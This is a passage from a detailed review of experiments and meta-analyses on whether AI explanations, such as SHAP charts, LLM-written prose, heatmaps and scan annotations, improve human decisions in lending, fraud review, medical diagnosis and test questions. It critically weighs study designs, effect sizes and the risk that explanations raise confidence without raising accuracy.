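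A bank can test a language model's explanation of its own lending recommendation by changing the fact the explanation cites and running the model again. If the explanation cites heavy credit use as the reason for refusal, but the model still recommends refusal when the file is changed to show no heavy credit use, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

### Turning SHAP values into sentences

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a list of features with their values and SHAP contributions, and a line about what the original model predicts. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that a living area of 2,090 square feet increases a house's predicted price by about $16,400. This matches the SHAP value, but the sentence omits that the $16,400 is relative to the background data. A reader could misunderstand it in the same way as a bar on a chart.

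GPT-4o also graded the texts for accuracy, completeness and style. Without sample texts to imitate, the writer earned full marks for accuracy but only 62% of the marks for style. With three handwritten samples, its style score rose to 92% and its accuracy score fell to 78%.

Some of the lost accuracy was probably due to grading errors, since the grader rejected at least one correct sentence about poisonous mushrooms. In the texts about malware, it may have marked down phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no information about other files. That seems fair, because the writer had none either. "Heavy use of credit" would likewise be a guess unless the language model knew how much credit other applicants use.

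A bank could use such a grader to withhold faulty texts and show the chart instead. Zytek and colleagues' grader matched human judgements of accuracy on 96% of 50 test texts. An early version often missed a reversed direction if the number was right, an error that could mislead an officer. The researchers fixed this by changing the grader's instructions but concluded that high-risk uses need further work. They did not test the texts on readers.

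### What readers gained from the prose

Martens, Hinns and colleagues tested explanations written by GPT-4 on readers in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025). They asked the model for a plausible story of at most eight sentences that covered the largest SHAP values and ended with a summary. Lay readers found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. However, the question was yes-or-no and the readers had no chart for comparison, so the figure does not show that prose is more convincing than a chart.

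In a separate survey, 68 lay people imagined they worked at a bank. They answered four kinds of question about a model's credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| How would changes in two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
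| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| What credit decision would you make? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. The largest gain is less impressive than it looks, because each story ended with a summary that readers could match to one of the options. The question about changing two features is also a doubtful test of understanding, because SHAP values don't determine what happens when a feature changes. Some of the differences could also be due to the cases, since every question concerned a different applicant.

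Most participants preferred the stories, and 79.0% found them easier to interpret. But people agreed with the model's decision equally often in both formats. We can infer little about appropriate reliance from this, because the survey did not measure whether the model's decisions were right.

In the paper's own example, the applicant's file lists him as renting, but GPT-4's story wrongly describes him as living in his own house. An officer could catch this by reading the file, but she might skip it because the story is so easy to read. In another of the surveys, five data scientists commented that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

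### More acceptance without better judgement

Experiments on reliance have mostly used self-explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people to judge either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the other groups also saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation.

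Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, although the researchers had expected persuasive text to make people less accurate. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, the only clear difference in reliance between any two groups. The most extreme text did not produce the highest reliance, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

An unplanned analysis suggested that the explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which is consistent with the unchanged accuracy. By the 100-case measure from the previous section, if a system is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and wrong advice, they make only 2 more correct decisions per 100. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models and expected similar results,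 but did not test those explanations on people.

The preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a newer model, GPT-5.1. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The model based its advice on photographs and technical details, and was right for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not measurably change how often participants overrode wrong advice.

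The experiment does not establish that the explanations helped people recognise right advice. Participants saw three times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so a change in how they treated right advice was much easier to detect than a change in how they treated wrong advice. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%. Discrimination, measured as the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, grew from 9.9 to 12.3 percentage points, but the researchers tested this increase directly and found that it was not significant.

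Accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, but participants would have reached 75% by accepting every recommendation. If participants had accepted both right and wrong advice 4.7 percentage points more often, that alone would have produced more than 2 of the 3 points gained.

In the same experiment, some participants saw separate verdicts for the photographs and the technical details as well as the overall advice. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them also made participants more likely to follow the advice. They accepted right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker support than agreement between two independent experts.

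### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for model-written explanations. The study tested university students on visual puzzles, which were grids of shapes with one panel missing, and on logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test.

In a first study, 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81. These figures cover both prose and heatmaps, so they do not show how much of the added confidence came from the prose.

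Two larger studies gave each student one form of support. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in each study.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Heatmap | 55.0% | – |
| Explanation by LSAT experts | – | 55.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 60.5% | 47.0% |

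On the logic questions, students who saw the model's explanation accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only the answer. They also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5%. Simply accepting more answers could not have raised both figures, so these students were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also outscored the AI alone, which got 60%.

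However, each group had only 20 students, and everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so an obvious flaw in one or two of the explanations could account for much of the improvement. Cohen and colleagues have also softened their conclusions. They originally argued that fluent explanations systematically raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. In the revised discussion, they report that the explanations, heatmaps and probabilities brought no significant further gains on the puzzles, and that no form of support was consistently best.

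Larger experiments with LSAT questions have been less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time. On two difficult questions, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it. Every group saw some form of explanation, so the experiment does not show whether the written explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues included a comparison group without explanations, and found that explaining the recommended answer to LSAT questions lowered people's accuracy when that answer was wrong.

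Bo and colleagues also tested a reminder to verify the advice. It improved appropriate reliance when people answered the logic questions, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Highlighting uncertain words or leaving the model's answer unstated led people to reject more wrong advice on the logic questions, but they also tended to reject more correct advice.

### Arguments for and against the answer

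An explanation normally gives reasons only for the system's answer. Palod and colleagues tested whether adding reasons against it helps. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight of the AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
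|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning steps | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the steps | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong, but their figures are more favourable to the other explanations. With the full reasoning steps, people accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with the two-sided explanation.

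The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% when people saw no explanation, 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 40.9% with two-sided ones. These figures do not support the claim that explanations increased false trust, although people accepted more wrong answers with one-sided arguments than in either of the other conditions.

Two-sided arguments are still promising because they reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a difference of 7 percentage points could be due to chance.

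Counterarguments can also mislead people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by language models, for or against an answer, shifted how plausible people found it. A fluent argument against a correct recommendation might therefore lead an officer to reject the recommendation, although this study measured ratings, not decisions.

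### Evidence shown beside the explanation

A screen can also show the material behind the advice. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked factual claims using an AI system's verdict and a figure for the system's certainty. Everyone could open two documents the system had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

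| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one, and neither explanation made a significant difference. They reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

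However, the explanations did change how people checked. People without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than people with one (55% to 57%). Some of those with an explanation may have treated it as an adequate summary. This did not measurably increase over-reliance here, but it could in a system whose summaries misrepresent the documents.

The experiment could not measure how much the documents helped, because everyone had access to them. It also made checking unusually easy. In earlier work cited by Warren and colleagues, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. People who do read the evidence may still misjudge it. Some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible, although none of the documents named its source.

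### Whether checkable content explains the results

The verification account from the previous section fits much of this pattern. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, and participants in the fact-checking experiment could check the verdicts against the documents. But an explanation of a predicted income, exam result or car price gives reasons without showing that the prediction is right. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues suggest that people struggled to connect verbal explanations with shapes.

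Some results fit this account less well. The LSAT experts' explanations were presumably at least as easy to check as the model's, but students who saw them did much worse. People could check common-sense answers against their own knowledge, yet arguments still swayed them. Cohen and colleagues also point out that their two tasks used different models, whose explanations differed in quality, so their experiments cannot show why the results differed.

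Checkable content therefore seems to help only when readers know enough to check it and do so. The officer's text could link "recently applied for more credit" to the entry in the applicant's file, which would help her catch errors such as GPT-4's invented house. She still could not use the link to determine whether 43 is the right score. To test whether links improve officers' decisions, a bank could give every officer the same text and add links for a random half. It could include some training cases in which the text contradicts the file and others in which the facts are correct but the recommendation is wrong.

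## Experiments with professionals doing their own work

Crowd workers who judge apartments or film reviews usually have no special knowledge of the task, and a mistake costs them a small bonus at most. A loan officer has seen hundreds of applicants, so she may notice a bad recommendation that a crowd worker would accept, or reject a good one because it contradicts her experience. She also has a queue of files to get through, and her manager may ask about loans that go bad. Any of these differences could change the effect of an explanation, but the direction of the change is hard to predict.

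Professionals also see a different selection of cases. At the online retailer in the first two experiments below, a model scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves most orders that score below 500 and declines those above 617, so analysts mainly review the orders in between. An explanation that works well for clear cases may not help with these orders.

### Fraud analysts and a benefit that disappeared

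In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts approve or decline real card transactions. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which credits each feature with the changes in score along a path through the model's decision trees. The analysts were more accurate with explanations than with just the data and score, but they were most accurate with the data alone.

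*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeat of the experiment with the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods, but with new transactions and a design closer to the analysts' real work.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent transactions | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
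| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy and similar counts | Share of revenue lost |
| Fake explanations | None | Random features, irrelevant features |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The new measure reflects the fact that mistakes differ in cost. With the values the researchers chose, it works out as

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of genuine orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

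Approving a genuine order counts for four times its value because the customer is likely to buy again. Declining a genuine order costs less than that, since many customers pay another way and come back. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, which includes the risk of attracting more fraud.

If 15 out of 100 orders are fraudulent and each is worth $100, an analyst who approves everything is right 85 times but loses 13.2% of the possible revenue. An analyst who catches 10 of the frauds and wrongly declines 15 genuine orders is right 80 times but loses only 7.9%.

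| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
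| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

None of the real explanations differed significantly from the score alone in revenue lost, accuracy or fraud caught. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The score itself saved 28 seconds, about 22 of which came from analysts escalating fewer transactions. The researchers counted each escalation as 600 seconds.

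The fake explanations cited things like the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts noticed that something was wrong. They rated the available information much lower and felt less confident than with real explanations, but their decisions were about as good. With real explanations, they said "I'm sure" over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone, but their decisions were no better.

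The new measure alone does not explain why the 2021 conclusion was reversed, because explanations did not improve plain accuracy in 2024 either. The lower fraud rate alone does not explain the reversal. If the analysts had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of genuine orders in a sample that was half fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 69% with the score alone and 64% to 65% with explanations.

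The analysts may have behaved differently when half the transactions were fraudulent, or when they could not escalate. Chance could also explain the different results, since three people made every decision in both experiments. Amarasinghe and colleagues made all their changes at once, so we cannot tell from their results which change mattered. They also showed the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the fake ones last. By then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations, which would make the fake ones look less harmful.

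Afterwards the analysts asked for context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the explanation to make the relevant information more prominent, which would save them time even if they learned little from the bars.

### Eight versions of the same chart

Some versions of Shapley values might help analysts more than others. In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions, which differ in how they fill in absent features, with a screen that had no explanation. Their 37 participants made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was a risk, using cases from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, but about two thirds already knew what Shapley values were.

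No version measurably improved accuracy, but three raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49 to 1.58. At an odds ratio of 1.5, someone who would otherwise report strong confidence in 40% of cases would report it in about 50%.

The accuracy result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. For the conditional version, which fills in absent features from similar past cases, the odds ratio was 0.99 with a standard error of 0.19. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, this estimate would be compatible with an accuracy of about 73% to 85% when they had one.

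Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that higher confidence with unchanged accuracy poses a severe risk of automation bias. This combination is a reason for concern, but they did not report whether participants accepted more wrong advice. An officer can become more confident in decisions she would have made anyway. That could still do harm, for example if she stops asking colleagues for a second opinion, but an experiment would have to measure it.

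The same study gives the most direct evidence on whether computer tests of an explanation predict its value to people. The version that replaces absent features with zeros did best on the deletion test of faithfulness, but participants were the least likely to call it clear. Another version, which uses only past cases with a particular kind of score, concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, but participants found it confusing too. Participants gave the best ratings to a version that draws each absent feature separately from past cases, although this produces many unrealistic applicants.

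The researchers then checked whether an individual explanation's test scores predicted its ratings. None of the standard measures predicted higher ratings for clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features had lower confidence ratings. A bank that picked its chart by deletion score could end up with the one its officers find most confusing, so it has to test clarity separately.

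Five of the seven authors have ties to Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. A finding that explanations do not help does little to promote the company. But Feedzai staff also took part in both earlier fraud experiments, so the three studies are not independent of one another.

### A biased model with a visible fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reject a score when they see that the model relied on something irrelevant. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

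The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be a cause. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older.

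About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which clearly showed the biased models' flaw. In one case the University of Michigan describes, the heatmap highlighted bone density (a sign of age) and areas outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model.

| Shown to the clinicians | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% interval |
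|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss. Without explanations, the loss came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

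This is stronger evidence than most in this field because the experiment was large, the participants were clinicians judging familiar illnesses, and the comparison group saw the same predictions without heatmaps. But it was an online survey, so no patient could be harmed. The participants also treat patients and do not specialise in reading X-rays, and a radiologist might have understood more from a heatmap that highlighted bone.

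### Explanations in clinical terms

Clinicians might make better use of explanations that resemble the reasons colleagues give one another. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision, saw a system's recommendation, and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a clinical explanation, and they accepted it most when it came with the clinical explanation.

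Greater acceptance would be useful in a hospital whose staff ignore a good system, but the experiment did not measure whether the final decisions were right. The result could therefore reflect either better judgement or more effective persuasion. Participants who trusted the system more, or found it more satisfying or usable, also tended to accept its advice more, which is consistent with both interpretations.

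People can find an explanation convincing because its reasons are familiar, even if they learn little from it. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One was pleased to see a blood marker at the top because they would have guessed it. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was, but understood after a short explanation.

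Accepting a recommendation is also more complicated for treatment than for a yes-or-no diagnosis. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues observed 24 intensive-care clinicians choosing treatments for real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a model's recommendations available. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the system. Some clinicians ignored the recommendations and some trusted them, but they often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation.

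A doctor treating sepsis might accept the recommended drug but give less fluid than the model suggests, then check the patient again in an hour. Researchers who record only "accepted" or "rejected" would have to force this decision into one category. The decision is also hard to score, because experts disagree about how to treat sepsis and a patient can die after a good decision. A loan officer makes a similar compromise when she approves a smaller loan than the applicant asked for.

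### Annotations on brain scans

The most encouraging result with doctors comes from a trial of AI advice on brain scans. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) described the trial before *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in 2026. The 125 participants, from ten countries, were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers, who were either doctors from other fields or medical trainees. Each looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 scans.

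In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), every participant read all the scans three times in separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (interval 1.49 to 2.28). If readers were right about 80% of scans on their own, they would be right about roughly 88% with this help.

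This figure overstates how much annotations help. It compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes the effect of the prediction alone. It also covers only the scans for which the AI was right, where following its advice can only help.

Gaube and colleagues' finding that annotated advice reduced under-reliance is better evidence. People cannot under-rely on advice they never received, so the relevant comparison here is with advice without annotations. The improvement was greatest for difficult scans that showed bleeding. Annotations did not save time, perhaps because readers had to look at the marked areas.

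The trial's main conclusion is that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This partly reflects how often the advice was correct. With correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on 10, a reader who rejects 15% of the correct advice makes 6 mistakes, while one who accepts half of the wrong advice makes 5. A hospital with a less accurate system could easily find the opposite.

Another experiment on brain images found a much smaller benefit from explanations. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 MRI scans were correct 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. They also saw the heatmap last, after two earlier looks at the scan, so even this small gain might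 not have come from the heatmap.

An annotation and a heatmap can look similar, but an annotation marks what the AI classified as bleeding, while a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the output. A radiologist can check an annotation by looking at the marked area. To use the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a clinician had to reason that a model influenced by bone was probably wrong about the lungs, and then diagnose the patient without it.

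In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists used a system that explained its diagnoses in words and marked the corresponding regions of the image. They trusted it more than a conventional system and felt more confident in their own diagnoses. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reported that dermatologists' diagnoses also became more accurate.

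The format of a written explanation may matter in a similar way. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow its mistakes when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format they know well. A list mostly leaves the reader to choose between diagnoses, without reasoning steps to check.

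The distinction is still a hypothesis. None of these experiments compared an annotation with a heatmap on the same scans with the same readers. The brain-scan trial and the chest X-ray study differed in the illness, the readers and the kind of error. Visible bleeding is also unusually easy to check, like the highlighted paths in the maze experiments.

### Whether expertise protects people

Explanations might help experts even where they fail to help lay people, because experts know enough to judge them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same kinds of explanation on both groups. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They gave 153 primary care doctors the much harder task of naming the condition in photographs of various skin diseases. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its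 confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

With the written explanation, lay people gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, they gained 8.6 and lost 14.6. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors used their own expertise to resist wrong advice.

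However, the doctors' accuracy could not fall much, because without AI their first answer was right in only 11.5% of these cases. A doctor can follow the AI completely, replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, and be no less accurate than before.

The researchers also classed people as deferential to the AI if they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. They found a higher share of deferential people among 320 medical students doing the same task than among the doctors. On average, each doctor saw 2.5 cases in which the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a roughly 74% chance of being classed as deferential. Less skilled people are more likely to meet the definition whether or not they defer, so the higher share among students is weak evidence that they deferred more. The same problem affects the finding that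 deferential participants had performed worse without AI.

The doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best without explanations, which is true of the averages. The written explanations seemed to help doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.494 with these explanations and 0.084 without AI.

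In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. The experiment supports the claim about beginners better than the claim about experts, since no explanation made the doctors more accurate than the prediction alone did.

Other experiments also suggest that expertise is not enough to ensure sound decisions. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians followed a biased model despite a visible fault. In the brain-scan trial, experienced radiologists rejected correct advice, as novices did. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, the professional analysts typically took about 12% less time per case than the other participants but were not measurably more accurate, though there were only five of them.

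Experts also differ from one another. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced the sonographers' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but trust, reliance and performance varied from person to person, so the average could hide some who did worse with help.

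### Missing comparison groups

Many of the favourable results come from experiments that could not show whether the explanations themselves helped. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery better with both a system's prediction and a SHAP explanation than with neither. The study had no condition with the prediction alone, so the explanation may have added nothing.

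The fraud experiment of 2024 shows how misleading it can be to leave out a comparison with the score alone. Accuracy was 76.6% with only the transaction data and between 80.9% and 83.2% with explained scores, which also shortened the average decision by 12 to 22 seconds. If the researchers had compared only these conditions, all three explanation methods would have looked successful. The comparison with the score alone shows that the score produced these gains and that the explanations reduced the time saved.

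A comparison can also fail because the advice is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice about patients' sore throats, but its participants saw only correct recommendations, so following the advice more often would have been enough to improve their results. The researchers acknowledge this and call for tests with different kinds of error.

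At least one positive result does not depend on a weak comparison. Annotations reduced under-reliance on advice about brain scans relative to unannotated advice, among readers who also saw wrong advice. But in the experiments that compared the same advice with and without an explanation, and measured whether decisions were right, attribution charts and heatmaps produced only one clear gain in accuracy. That was the 2021 fraud result, and the gain did not appear again when the experiment was repeated with the same three analysts.

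## What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into a weighted average that usually gives more weight to more precise results. Experiments measure performance in different ways, so researchers first convert each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average).

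Suppose officers with explanations decide 76% of cases correctly, officers without them decide 75% correctly, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standardised mean difference is then (76 − 75) / 10 = 0.1. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

A single experiment can easily miss an effect of 0.1. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,600 people who see explanations and 1,600 who don't. The chest X-ray experiment, with 457 clinicians, was large for this field.

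### Explained advice and plain advice

The most direct pooled evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which covers 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between options, for example judging whether a borrower would repay or a mushroom was edible. Each study compared separate groups of people.

| Comparison | Participants | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
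|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations vs no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations vs advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

To get a sense of these sizes, imagine picking one person from each group at random. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that the person with explanations scores higher is

Φ(d / √2)

where d is the standardised mean difference and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 0.09, the chance is 52.5%, when 50% would mean no difference at all. Even at the top of the interval, 0.16, it is only 54.5%. The average benefit of explanations in tasks like these is therefore small at best.

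An effect of 0.52 corresponds to a 64% chance, but this comparison combines the benefits of the explanation and the advice. A company selling a decision support system could quote the larger figure as evidence that its explanations work, although most of the gain seems to come from the advice.

The smaller figure depends partly on what counts as advice alone, because Haag included systems that showed a confidence score with the prediction. Where that score already helped people decide when to accept the advice, an explanation could add less.

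### Smaller effects in better studies

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. The rating covered how researchers assigned people to groups, whether anything interfered with the planned comparison, whether data were missing, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Common problems were that researchers left out details of how they assigned people to groups and that they excluded participants after assigning them.

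| Risk of bias | Studies | Effect of explanations compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The study counts cover the whole meta-analysis, including a few studies without an advice-only group. The three effects differed by a statistically significant amount. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so their results are compatible with no benefit. The middle estimate is less certain than the paper implies, because its reported p-value of 0.02 conflicts with the interval printed beside it, which includes zero.

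Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls from 0.09 to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. It is no longer statistically significant, but the estimate has barely changed. Explanations probably help a little on average, and the true benefit may be closer to 0.05 than to 0.09.

The same pattern did not appear in comparisons with no advice, where the effect was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that explanations add to the benefit of advice therefore depends partly on the weaker studies, but the evidence that advice helps people does not.

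Haag departed from the rating tool by calling a study low-risk if its only problem was the lack of a published analysis plan, because many fields do not expect one. Readers of such a study cannot tell whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported the most favourable. A separate test found no sign that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

### No clear winner among types of explanation

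| Type of explanation | Effect compared with advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the effect of attributions is statistically significant, but a direct test found no significant difference between the three types, so this does not show that attributions work better than the other two. Their interval is much narrower, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The categories are also broad. "Feature attributions" include bar charts, highlighted words and heatmaps, and "counterfactuals" include rules that state which facts are enough to keep a prediction the same.

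Such rankings are unstable, as an earlier version of the analysis shows. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered 14 articles and also found an overall effect of 0.09. But attributions ranked last, at 0.06, behind counterfactuals at 0.17 and examples at 0.18. In the version from two years later, attributions ranked above counterfactuals.

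Haag suggests that the value of an explanation depends on how well it fits the task. A display that suits a quick yes-or-no decision may work poorly for exploring how an outcome could change. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis cannot confirm it because it did not rate how well each explanation fitted its task.

### Earlier results and simple counts

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had found much the same with only nine articles. Advice with explanations beat no advice by 0.59 (interval 0.39 to 0.79). It beat advice alone by 0.07, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30 because this comparison had only 999 observations.

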